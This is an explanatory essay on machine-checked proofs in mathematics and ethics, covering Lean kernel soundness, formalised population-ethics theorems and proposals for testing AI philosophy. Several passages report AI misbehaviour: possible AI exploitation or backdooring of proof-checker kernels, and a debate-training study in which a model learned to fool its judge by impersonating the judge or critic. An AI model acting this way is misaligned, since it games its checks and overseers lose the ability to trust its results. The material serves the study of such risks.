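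Paulson also criticizes Lean's design. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, whereas Isabelle derives them from a small set of more basic principles. A mistake in a derivation may leave the user without a theorem, but it cannot produce a false one. Paulson admits that the derivations are tedious to write and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though fewer than some of its rivals. This is a good argument for smaller kernels, but it doesn't much help people who already have millions of lines of Lean.

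Lean's developers responded by proving that a kernel is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes this kernel, con-leche, which people later used to check the Riemann proof. Under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, Claude wrote con-leche and a proof that everything it accepts can be interpreted within set theory. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors, so Breitner also used AI to produce a version in another programming language, Rust. Users can now run both versions, as well as nanoda and other kernels, with a single command.

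De Moura says that the current approach to external kernels cannot handle very large developments. He mentions one project with more than 50 million lines of Lean and proposals for libraries of over a billion. People are also least able to read projects of this size.

So far there is little sign of AI systems secretly looking for kernel bugs instead of writing proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, and dismisses apparent examples as publicity stunts. This is only mildly reassuring, since a successful exploit could be hard to notice.

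### Hales on the logic and the software

A perfectly programmed kernel would still be unreliable if the logic it implemented were inconsistent. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses, and a version of that logic back into set theory. The second translation needs extra axioms asserting that certain very large infinite sets exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove a closer match. Lean's logic and set theory with those extra axioms can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. So a mathematician who is comfortable with that version of set theory has no special reason to worry that Lean's logic is inconsistent.

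Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of Hales's essay, reports that he sees great potential in AI-written formal proofs but worries about AI helping to inspect and repair the programs that check them. If an AI system scanned a checker's kernel for bugs, how could anyone show that it had not left a hidden flaw, or even a back door?

The worry is reasonable, because an OpenAI system searched the official kernel, Claude wrote con-leche, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish proofs that these kernels check. But nobody has to trust Claude about con-leche, because the official kernel, which people wrote, checks its correctness proof. A back door would have to get past the official kernel and then go unnoticed when nanoda and other kernels checked the same proofs. That would be hard, though the Collatz disproof did get past two kernels at once. People still have to confirm that con-leche's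 correctness theorem states the right thing, which is Buzzard's first question.

### Is a Lean certificate an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that believing them is "basically an appeal to authority". Even a perfect kernel would not satisfy him, because by his standard he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

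The standard comes from Descartes, who wanted to accept nothing that he could still doubt. He recognised that this was impractical for most knowledge of the world, since the senses can deceive, but Friedman thinks that mathematicians can meet the standard because they study abstract objects. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a sceptic, who accepts only what necessarily follows. Friedman's teachers played the sceptic even when they already knew that his claims were true, because answering them was part of his training. Lean mechanises the sceptic's role, but when Lean rejects a proof and an AI system corrects the proof, no person has been through the exchange.

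The best reply is that Friedman's standard excludes not only Lean but also the published theorems that mathematicians take on trust, whose proofs leave gaps. Nesterov calls the idea that mathematical proof is absolute "a convenient lie". If accepting a Lean result is an appeal to authority, so is citing a theorem from a journal, and the journal's authority is usually harder to test. Doubters can rarely find out what a referee checked, but they can run a Lean proof again on another computer, with a kernel by another programmer, and can try to break the kernel, as Kumar did. Relying on Lean is therefore more like relying on a well-tested measuring instrument than deferring to an expert. Friedman is still right that a certificate does not give anyone the understanding that comes from working through a proof, but this does not show that the certificate gives weak grounds for belief.

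His objection is stronger when applied to the statement. No kernel can confirm that 5,600 lines of Lean define the groups that mathematicians have in mind. Most people will have to rely on someone who has read the definitions, and there may be no such person yet for the classification of finite simple groups.

So when people delegate a proof to an AI system and check it with Lean, they still have to judge the statement and its definitions, but not the proof. This can save a lot of work. For OpenAI's result on the zeta function, a reader has to understand only the nine-line statement. But the saving depends on people having already agreed on the definitions and written them down, which for mathlib took more than 700 contributors.

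AI systems now also write definitions, much faster than people can review them. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, in about 16 million lines. Each item in the Lean code links to the passage it formalises, so a geometer can compare the two without searching. But the geometer still has to do the comparison and know the subject well enough to notice when a definition is subtly wrong.

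## The view that part of ethics can be checked by machine

Moral philosophy already has theorems, and a proof assistant can check a proof about the value of populations as easily as one about prime numbers. So part of ethics could use the arrangement that worked in mathematics: an untrusted AI system looks for proofs, the proof assistant's kernel checks them, and people read only the statements. Reading the statements might be easier than in mathematics, because the premises of a typical theorem in ethics fit on one page and use ideas most readers already have, while the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups fill thousands of lines.

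The writer Michael Dickens has proposed using AI in this way. He expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at most other subjects, because nobody knows how to train a system on questions whose answers nobody can grade. He makes an exception for proofs, which usually start from a few plausible axioms and derive something controversial. The mathematics is often easier than undergraduate coursework. The hard part is finding axioms that lead to a new result, and an AI system can try many more combinations than a person. Dickens thinks philosophers have written few such proofs, but a commenter on the proposal guessed that about a tenth of papers in analytic philosophy contain one, which would mean hundreds a year.

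### What a checker would have caught

One of Dickens's examples is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. According to Dickens's summary, some version of utilitarianism must be true if everyone's preferences between gambles obey the standard rules of consistency, and if an outcome is better overall whenever it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. The same commenter pointed out that the summary leaves out the premise that the overall ranking must obey the rules of consistency too. Someone who cares about giving people fair chances might well deny that premise. In Lean, the proof would fail without it, so nobody could leave it out by accident.

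A subtler mistake affected one of the best-known results in population ethics. That result is an impossibility theorem, a proof that several individually attractive conditions cannot all hold together. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) gives five conditions on how to rank populations and argues that no ranking satisfies them all. This was the sixth such theorem Arrhenius had published. Teruji Thomas's 12-page note *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016) shortens the proofs of all six and finds a mistake in the sixth.

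The mistake concerns the order of two choices. One of the five conditions is roughly that adding enough excellent lives to a population is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living. Arrhenius let the number of terrible lives depend on who already existed, but the proof needs a single number that works whoever exists. The two claims differ as "everyone has a mother" differs from "someone is everyone's mother". Elliott Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, adopts the stronger condition and still finds it compelling, so the mistake does little to weaken the theorem. But the theorem had been in print since 2009, and a kernel would have rejected the faulty step immediately.

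Dickens also tried the proposal out. In three sessions with different guidance, Claude wrote three new impossibility proofs. Dickens gave them only a quick check for errors and was not very impressed:

- The first proof showed that being unsure which moral theory is right does not help anyone escape Arrhenius's theorem. Dickens thought this somewhat interesting but obvious.
- The second was about a value system that tries both to maximise welfare and to reduce the most severe complaint that any individual has. Claude argued that such a system either ranks outcomes inconsistently or collapses into a single scale. The definition of a complaint did all the work.
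- The third gave five reasonable-sounding axioms for the behaviour of an AI agent and showed that no agent can satisfy all five. It was a special case of a result that the economist Amartya Sen had published in 1970.

The commenter found further faults. The first proof introduced an axiom called Agreement and never used it. Claude half admitted this, then defended the axiom, then admitted it fully. Another of Claude's proofs about populations relied on a vague axiom requiring a ranking to compare any two populations that differ by "at most some fixed bounded amount". Claude gave a few examples but never specified the amount. Since any two finite populations differ by some bounded amount, the axiom might cover every pair or only very similar ones.

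A proof assistant would have helped with both of these. Lean can warn about assumptions that a proof never uses, and it cannot accept an axiom with "e.g." in place of a number. It would not have helped with the second and third proofs, whose main fault was that Dickens learned nothing from them. Claude noticed, without being asked, that the second proof depended on a definition and that the third followed from Sen's result.

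Three sessions are a very small trial compared with DeepMind's search on the Erdős problems. Dickens suggests having many copies of a model write dozens of proofs while another model discards the trivial ones. But DeepMind's search had fixed targets, whereas Claude had to invent the statements as well as prove them. Philosophers could supply better targets. Arrhenius's later theorems improve on earlier ones by replacing a condition with a logically weaker one that is harder to reject. A machine can check that the new condition is weaker and that the contradiction still follows, so people would only need to judge whether the new condition is more convincing.

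### A proof in nine steps

The first of Arrhenius's theorems, in Thomas's version, is short enough to work through in full. It numbers levels of lifetime welfare with whole numbers. A life at level 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living. In the example below, a life at level 10 is excellent. The theorem has two premises:

1. **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with the higher welfare level is better.
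2. **Quantity.** For any number of people at one level above 1, some number of people at the next level down would be at least as good.

The conclusion is that, for any number of people with excellent lives, the existence of some larger number of people with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

The example starts with one million people at level 10. Quantity does not specify how many people it takes to make up for each step down, so the example assumes that doubling the population is always enough. Below, ≤ means "is no better than" and < means "is worse than".

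```
  1 million people at level 10
≤ 2 million at level 9
≤ 4 million at level 8
≤ 8 million at level 7
≤ 16 million at level 6
≤ 32 million at level 5
≤ 64 million at level 4
≤ 128 million at level 3
≤ 256 million at level 2
< 256 million at level 3
```

The first eight comparisons use Quantity and the last uses Egalitarian Dominance. Together they show that 256 million people at level 3 are better than one million at level 10. Quantity shows only that the larger population is at least as good, so the proof goes down to level 2, and the last step back up to level 3 makes the larger population strictly better. The proof would also work with a different starting population, and a multiplier other than two would change only the size of the final population.

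Joining the comparisons also requires betterness to be transitive, a third assumption that Thomas states before the theorems. Transitivity means that if one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

Thomas's text gives the number of uses of Quantity here as A − 3, where A is the top level, but getting from level A down to level 2 takes A − 2. The example therefore needs eight steps, not seven. The slip is harmless because the chain of comparisons is right, but it suggests that even a careful author correcting someone else's proof would benefit from a machine check.

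### What the numbering assumes

Quantity is plausible only if each step down is small. Thomas compares a step to the welfare someone gains from eating a gram of chocolate, so a realistic scale would have far more than ten levels. If a single step led from an excellent life to one barely worth living, Quantity would just be the Repugnant Conclusion. The proof therefore assumes that a finite series of small steps connects the two kinds of life, which Thornley calls Finite Fine-Grainedness.

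Arrhenius openly states and defends a version of this assumption, that there are only finitely many welfare levels between any two. He argues that welfare probably cannot be divided ever more finely, even in principle, and that if it could be, one could select a series of closely spaced levels and run the proof on those. The second argument is a good answer to someone who thinks welfare is continuous, but not to someone who thinks it has a gap.

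Thornley uses a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp to show why there might be a gap. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful and cheerful and die at 77, or the life of an oyster that feels only mild pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's. If the difference lies in something like love or autonomy, there might be no series of small improvements that leads from the oyster's life to Haydn's.

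Lexical totalism makes this precise by giving each life two numbers, one for higher goods, such as autonomy, and one for lower goods, such as mild pleasure. The theory ranks populations by their total of higher goods and uses lower goods only to break ties. If Haydn's life is (1, 0) and a very long oyster life is (0, 1,000,000), Haydn's is better. It is also better than any number of these oyster lives, since they would add nothing to the first total.

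Suppose that, in the nine-step proof, lives at level 6 and above contain a higher good and lives at level 5 and below do not. The proof then fails at the step from level 6 to level 5. A lexical totalist thinks that 16 million people at level 6 are better than any number at level 5, because the difference between those levels is not small. Lexical totalism also satisfies all five conditions of Arrhenius's sixth theorem when they are stated in ordinary language, so it is a counterexample to the theorem. Thornley credits this point to Thomas and Erik Carlson.

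A proof assistant could easily hide this problem. Someone formalising the first theorem in Lean might begin like this:

```
structure Population where
  size : ℕ
  welfare : ℕ

def Quantity (atLeastAsGood : Population → Population → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ m w : ℕ, 1 < w →
    ∃ q : ℕ, atLeastAsGood ⟨q, w - 1⟩ ⟨m, w⟩
```

The first three lines use two natural numbers, size and welfare level, to describe a population in which everyone is equally well off. The rest states Quantity: for any m people at a level w above 1, some number q of people at level w − 1 would be at least as good. The line `welfare : ℕ` already rules out lexical totalism's scale, even though it looks neutral, because there are only finitely many natural numbers between any two. Lean's list of axioms would not show this assumption, because the author has put it in a definition.

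The kernel would correctly accept the resulting theorem, but a reader could mistake it for a theorem about welfare as people ordinarily understand it. Thornley makes the same point about Arrhenius's conditions, which each have an informal and an exact version. The informal versions refer to lives that are "slightly" better, while the exact versions refer to adjacent levels. If the scale has a gap, some adjacent levels are far apart, and the exact versions no longer match the informal ones. No mathematician would defend a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros, but philosophers can disagree about whether `welfare : ℕ` is wrong, because they disagree about what makes a life good.

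Thornley proves new theorems that avoid that disagreement. No real decision is certain to produce a particular population, so the theorems are about how to rank prospects, which are options that might lead to any of several populations. Even if there is a gap between welfare levels, the probability of falling across it can rise by tiny amounts.

One of Arrhenius's conditions, Non-Elitism, implies that large enough gains to people who are worse off can make up for a small loss to one person. In Thornley's version, the gains only have to make up for a small increase in the risk of a loss. Suppose mild pleasure for some number of people could make up for a one-in-a-thousand increase in one person's risk of losing autonomy. After a thousand such increases, the person is certain to lose autonomy, and a thousand times as many people have gained mild pleasure. If each change leaves things at least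 as good as before, so do all thousand together. This is the original condition applied across the gap, and the impossibility follows.

The increase in risk can be as small as the critic likes. Thornley considers a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰. A coin with that chance of heads, tossed a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, would almost certainly never have landed heads. If lexical totalists rank prospects by expected value, they must hold that even so small an increase in risk to one person's autonomy outweighs any amount of mild pleasure for others. They can accept this, but it is harder to believe than the original view about Haydn and the oyster.

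This exchange is good evidence that proofs can advance ethics. Critics found an assumption and built a theory that denied it, and the reply was a new theorem that did not need the assumption. An AI system could plausibly have produced either the counterexample or the reply, and a machine could check both. But people first had to notice that the whole-number scale was open to dispute.

### Moral arguments in Isabelle

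Philosophers and computer scientists have already put some moral arguments into Isabelle, Paulson's proof assistant. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encode Parfit's mere addition paradox, a short argument which, repeated many times, leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. It compares three populations. Everyone in A has an excellent life. A+ contains the same number of people living equally well, plus a second group whose lives are good but less so. B is the same size as A+, and everyone in it is equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A+ but below that in A. Three claims then look plausible:

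1. A is better than B.
2. A+ is at least as good as A, because adding people with good lives does not make things worse.
3. B is better than A+, because its average is higher and its welfare is equally shared.

Isabelle has one tool that searches for proofs and another that searches for counterexamples. The first showed that the three claims contradict each other if betterness is transitive. When Parent and Benzmüller removed transitivity, the second found a small model in which all three claims hold.

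Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, would give up transitivity to avoid the paradox, but many others find this too drastic. Parent and Benzmüller found that weakening transitivity can be enough. One weaker requirement, acyclicity, forbids only circles in which each thing is strictly better than the next. A can then be better than B, and B better than A+, as long as A and A+ are equally good. Acyclicity would also block the Repugnant Conclusion in the nine-step proof, because someone could accept every comparison and still reject the conclusion.

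They report the same result for quasi-transitivity, which requires strict betterness, but not equal goodness, to carry over from one comparison to the next. The encoding avoids a contradiction because it applies this requirement to possible worlds, and several worlds can fit the description "population A". If exactly one world fitted each description, then A being better than B, and B better than A+, would make A better than A+, which contradicts the paradox's second claim. So anyone who wants to use quasi-transitivity to escape the paradox also has to defend letting several worlds fit one description.

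The results also depend on what "best" means. Parent and Benzmüller's main encoding counts an option as best if it is at least as good as every alternative. If "best" instead means that no alternative is better, transitivity alone produces a contradiction only when the number of possible worlds is finite. The automated tools confirmed this contradiction for up to seven worlds, but Parent and Benzmüller had to prove the general case by hand. Lean's users rarely face this kind of choice because they share one logic, while logicians who study obligation have several. Parent and Benzmüller warn that their field is less standardised than related areas.

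Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to freedom and well-being, and grant the same right to every other agent, or contradict themselves. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. If the argument worked from premises that no agent could deny, a machine-checked proof of it would settle a moral question rather than only show that plausible claims conflict.

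*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) presents an Isabelle version of Gewirth's argument. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), the steps of the formal proof correspond directly to Gewirth's own, and automated provers helped to find and fix some minor problems in the argument. The formal proof does not end the long controversy over Gewirth's work, but a critic who doubts that needing freedom gives anyone a right to it can now find the formal premise that makes this connection and reject it.

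The formalisation also discusses a proposal by the researcher Kornai to use Gewirth's principle to make a very capable AI respect human rights. But a proof that an agent would contradict itself by violating people's rights does not stop the agent from violating them, so engineers would still have to build a system that avoids such contradictions.

Machine checks can matter more when nobody has noticed that the premises conflict. Parent and Benzmüller mention the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. In 2013 an automated prover found that the argument's axioms were inconsistent, which readers had missed, so that version of the argument did not support its conclusion. A moral theory with many principles could have the same defect, and a machine is suited to looking for it.

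A machine can also find a conflict that the encoding created. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model picks out moral dilemmas in passages of text and translates them into constraints for Z3, a program that tests whether a set of constraints can all hold together. According to the prompt, the two duties in a dilemma should be mutually exclusive where possible. In Ann's case, the model might encode one duty as "Ann keeps her promise" and the other as "Ann does not keep her promise". Z3 would correctly report a contradiction. But if Ann could save the child and still arrive in time for lunch, the contradiction would come from the translation.

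### Arguments with uncertain premises

Most moral arguments are not deductive proofs from premises that everyone is sure of. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes Pensatura, a system that Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing to deal with this. In their working prototype, AI models look up sources, develop arguments, consider objections and put together an answer to a philosophical question. The prototype sends formalised arguments to Lean and keeps its past work so that later inquiries can reuse or challenge it.

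Each argument in Pensatura lists its premises, which it treats jointly, and includes a separate claim about how strongly they support the conclusion. People or AI models can dispute that claim directly. In one of Clay's examples, an AI company is deciding how much authority to give a research system that has passed its safety tests but also helped design them. People might agree on both facts and still disagree about how strongly they support trusting the system. If the argument were deductive, Lean could settle whether the conclusion follows. Otherwise, someone has to judge how strong the support is, and Pensatura has what its developers call "machinery for probabilistic assessment".

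Taking premises jointly matters because small doubts add up. For someone who is 90% confident in each of three premises, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 70%. If the premises are independent, it is about 73%. An argument with ten such premises could be valid and still give almost no reason to believe its conclusion.

The same arithmetic lets someone who is unsure about ethics use a checked theorem to find inconsistencies in their confidence levels. Suppose a philosopher is 99% confident in Egalitarian Dominance, 95% confident in transitivity and 90% confident in Quantity, all on the whole-number scale. Their doubts total 16%, so they should be at least 84% confident in the Repugnant Conclusion. If they are only 10% confident in it and want to stay there, their doubts about the three premises must total at least 90%. The theorem doesn't determine how to divide those doubts,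 or whether to become more confident in the Repugnant Conclusion instead.

Clay reports that Pensatura processes about two billion tokens, or fragments of text, a day and expects that to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. Clay is also asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success, which a mathematician running a proof search in Lean does not need to ask.

### Which premise to give up

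Thomas and Arrhenius present the same results in different ways. Thomas says the premises imply a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius makes rejecting such a conclusion one of the conditions and says they cannot all be true. A kernel would accept either version, and each is easy to derive from the other. But the first looks like an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, while the second looks like a reason to think something has gone wrong.

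People can respond to the nine-step proof in several ways, each with a drawback. A critical-level theorist, for example, might count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above 4.5.

| Response | Which step it rejects, whatever the numbers | What it has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | None | 256 million lives barely worth living are better than one million excellent ones |
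| Critical-level theory, with a threshold of 4.5 | Level 5 to level 4 | Adding enough mildly good lives is worse than adding some terrible ones |
| Lexical totalism, with a higher good from level 6 up | Level 6 to level 5 | No amount of mild pleasure outweighs a minute risk to one person's autonomy |
| Acyclicity in place of transitivity | None, but the steps do not add up | A series of changes, none of them for the worse, can end in a worse outcome |

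Arrhenius designed the later theorems partly to make these consequences harder to accept. Some philosophers are willing to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so he replaced it with a more extreme version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that a population with many people who suffer terribly and enough people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than one in which everyone's life is excellent. Total utilitarians have to accept this too. Another condition, Weak Non-Sadism, rules out the consequence in the critical-level row.

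More theorems of this kind would be valuable. Philosophers could learn from them that an appealing theory has an unnoticed implication, or that two theories that seem very different both require rejecting the same principle. AI could probably find many such theorems, and proof assistants would remove most of the worry about errors in the reasoning. Before letting AI systems make large decisions about future populations, people could at least require them to set out what each theory implies, with a checked proof of each implication.

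Even a complete list would not settle whether such a system should side with the totalists or the critical-level theorists, who can agree on every theorem and still give opposite answers. Parent and Benzmüller similarly leave it to philosophers to decide whether their encoding makes the Repugnant Conclusion more or less attractive. To decide that, philosophers need some way to test the premises.

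## The view that other tests can stand in for a proof checker

No proof assistant can check whether Quantity, the premise that enough slightly worse lives can make up for fewer better ones, is true. But people know many things they cannot check directly. *Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, gives the examples that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false signs of great age. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers know some moral truths too, such as that average utilitarianism is wrong. This theory ranks populations by average welfare, so it implies that adding people with terrible lives is an improvement if everyone else's lives are even worse.

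Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for getting such questions right, but the general ability to reason that came with this turned out to work on philosophy as well. So a process that produces philosophical knowledge already exists, and engineers who aim for such knowledge directly could plausibly copy or improve on that process. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but does not say when. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks such systems would likely get closer to the right answers than people do, even if they never reached them.

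The example of the stars is weaker than it looks. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter, which published the essay, pointed out that people believe in those stars because of a well-tested theory of physics, which gives no reason to think a star vanishes when its light can no longer reach Earth. No such theory counts against average utilitarianism. People reject it because of their judgements about cases like the one with the terrible lives, so the argument works only for someone who thinks such judgements can amount to knowledge. Anyone who denies this has to doubt human moral knowledge too, in which case the lack of a checker is not a special problem for AI.

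Another doubt is that an AI that has never felt pain might not understand what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI systems learn human intuitions from human writing, and that people could build conscious systems if the work turned out to require consciousness.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy by default, and worries more about whether it will be disposed to do it. Bentham's Bulldog is less sure that AI will become capable by default, and ranks current models above most undergraduates but below PhD students. Even if Carlsmith is right, people would still have to distinguish a system doing good philosophy from one producing a convincing imitation. They could use Lean for this in mathematics but would need other tests in ethics, and several people have proposed some.

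### Grading for skill, one generation at a time

Bentham's Bulldog calls one proposal the "escalating ladder":

1. Human philosophers write test questions and grade an AI system's answers for the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to improve the system until it reasons somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. That system grades the next one, which grades its own successor, and so on.

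This works only if graders can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog finds that plausible, because it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good than to do philosophy at his level. A commenter replied that this was "not at all obvious". The comparison with proofs supports it only a little, because someone can check each step of a proof they could never have found, but someone who follows every step of a moral argument may still miss the objection that defeats it. It would take experiments to find out how well philosophers grade work above their own level.

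Mistakes could also build up. If each generation independently had a 95% chance of grading soundly, there would be only about a 60% chance that ten in a row all did.

A more basic problem is that skill might not favour one answer. A skilled totalist would accept Quantity and a skilled critical-level theorist would reject it, yet both could get top marks. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal utilitarian might be no better a philosopher than the ideal Kantian, who bases ethics on duty and respect for persons. In that case the ladder could lead to several different moral theories. Bentham's Bulldog hopes instead that enough skill in philosophy lets people see which moral theories are true, just as enough skill in biology lets them see that evolution happened. But biologists also had evidence from fossils and anatomy, which was the same whatever anyone believed at the start. The closest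 thing in ethics is judgements about cases, which the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian may not share.

Graders would mostly ignore conclusions, but Bentham's Bulldog would let them count a sufficiently wrong one, such as that the Earth is flat, as evidence of bad reasoning. This exception could do a lot of damage in ethics. A grader who found the Repugnant Conclusion absurd would mark totalists down, and training would pass that opinion on to every later generation of models.

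### Competing rules of reasoning

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan may be one from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general theories. All would answer questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers. People would then put moral questions to the systems that did best.

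Shulman explained the idea in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Developers would write rules of good reasoning in plain language, and an AI system would judge whether an answer follows them. One rule might be to ask whether the same evidence would seem convincing if it favoured the other political side, and another might be to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. Researchers would measure how much the rules improve accuracy on questions with known answers, and keep the set as small and simple as possible, because a long enough list could dictate the desired answer to every question.

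Developers would then train an AI system to deceive people while obeying the rules. The aim is to find rules strict enough that a deceptive system cannot succeed while following them, but an honest system can.

Shulman has some evidence that a single rule can make a big difference. When researchers repeat studies from prestigious journals, they get the original result only about half the time. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, where they accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. Shulman says these studies hold up about as well as they should. Developers could also try the rules on harder problems, such as asking a system to predict quantum mechanics from only the data available in 1900. This is more like philosophy than school mathematics is, because the evidence would point towards an answer without settling it.

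The plan would probably improve many moral arguments, because they often depend on false factual claims. Shulman mentions people who opposed letting women into a profession on the grounds that women did not want to enter it. If that were true, a ban would have been unnecessary. A system with a good record on factual questions could expose premises like this one.

Suppose the AI systems that give the most weight to simplicity do best at physics. In population ethics, they might favour total utilitarianism, because adding up everyone's welfare is simple, and so accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Systems that give more weight to judgements about particular cases might reject it. The physics results would be good evidence that simplicity is a guide to truth in physics, but critics of total utilitarianism can deny that it is a guide to truth in ethics.

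Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about uncheckable ones, and that a system might need the right moral intuitions to start with. But if this plan could not produce good philosophy, Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to see how anyone could be sure that an AI system had found the right answers.

A commenter on Forethought's newsletter disagreed with that last step, arguing that if ethics differs from the checkable subjects, people can think about how it differs and adjust, instead of relying on test scores alone. The reply was to add ethics and philosophy questions whose answers people are already confident about. The commenter thought this was better but not enough, saying that people should also ask whether a system's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves, and that they need some method for deciding which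 answers to label as right.

The extra questions would be useful, because a system that approved of torture for fun would fail them, however good it was at physics. But totalists and critical-level theorists both condemn torture for fun, so a system that held either view would pass. To distinguish the two, the test would need a disputed question, such as whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true, and whoever wrote the answer key would have to settle the dispute in advance.

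### Agreement between rivals' systems

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several different systems and comparing their conclusions. If the systems are finding the truth, their conclusions should agree. If the conclusions agree only on some subjects, people could trust the systems on those subjects.

Shulman describes how this could work between people who distrust each other. Computer scientists on the political left and right would each train a system to make accurate predictions, then use interpretability techniques, which examine the inside of a neural network, to find out what the system represents as true. If the systems gave the same answer, neither side would have to trust the other's developers. Shulman compares this to geology and palaeontology, where scientists from religions with incompatible creation stories agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived.

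Not everyone could take part. Shulman points out that a country or company behind in AI may be unable to build its own system, and that most voters could not make sense of a neural network if given one. They would have to rely on people they trust to help train or audit the systems.

Agreement between systems is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. If three judges this accurate had made mistakes independently, their majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time.

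In ethics, shared mistakes could be much harder to notice. If rival companies had trained AI systems on the writings of a society that took slavery for granted, all the systems might have approved of slavery, because they would have learned from the same books. Shulman's plan to train for predictive accuracy is a partial answer. Events can show that a prediction is wrong even if the books support it, but events can't show in the same way that a moral principle is wrong.

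The systems might also never agree on the hard questions, for the same reason that the ladder might lead to several places. Their disagreement would still be useful. If well-built systems were split over Quantity, a government would have some reason to avoid irreversible choices that are good only if Quantity is true.

### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a test in which AI systems look for each other's mistakes. Two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper says needs to be tested by experiment in each setting.

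One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a judge could settle a question too big to check directly. In a small version, Alice claims that there are five primes from 1 to 8, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7).

1. Alice has to say how the five divide between the two halves of the range. She says two from 1 to 4, and three from 5 to 8.
2. Bob challenges the second half. Alice divides it again: one prime in 5 and 6, and two in 7 and 8.
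3. Bob challenges the last pair, so Alice has to maintain that 8 is prime.
4. The judge sees that 8 is 2 × 4, and Alice loses.

For a range of a million numbers, about 20 halvings would be enough. The judge never has to count the primes, because if Alice's total is false, she will end up making a false claim about some single number.

In the Future of Life Institute's interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving presented debate as a practical stand-in for reflective equilibrium. Nobody has time to consider every argument on a question, but two debaters trying to win should bring up the most important ones. Irving mentioned an experiment in which employers replied more often to résumés with white-sounding names than to identical résumés with black-sounding names. A debater could warn the employer to ignore the name and look at the applicant's experience. Most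 employers would presumably accept that correction, so debate could bring their decisions closer to their own considered judgements.

The best recent evidence that debate can supply a training signal comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a judge, a weaker model that did not have the answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or a critic. When the researchers also trained a critic to attack each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

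The model's own accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the real answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak with the critic but fell without it. This stability matters more for ethics than the small gain in peak accuracy, because nobody training a system on moral questions would have an answer key for deciding when to stop.

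Debate did not work automatically, though. In early trials with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

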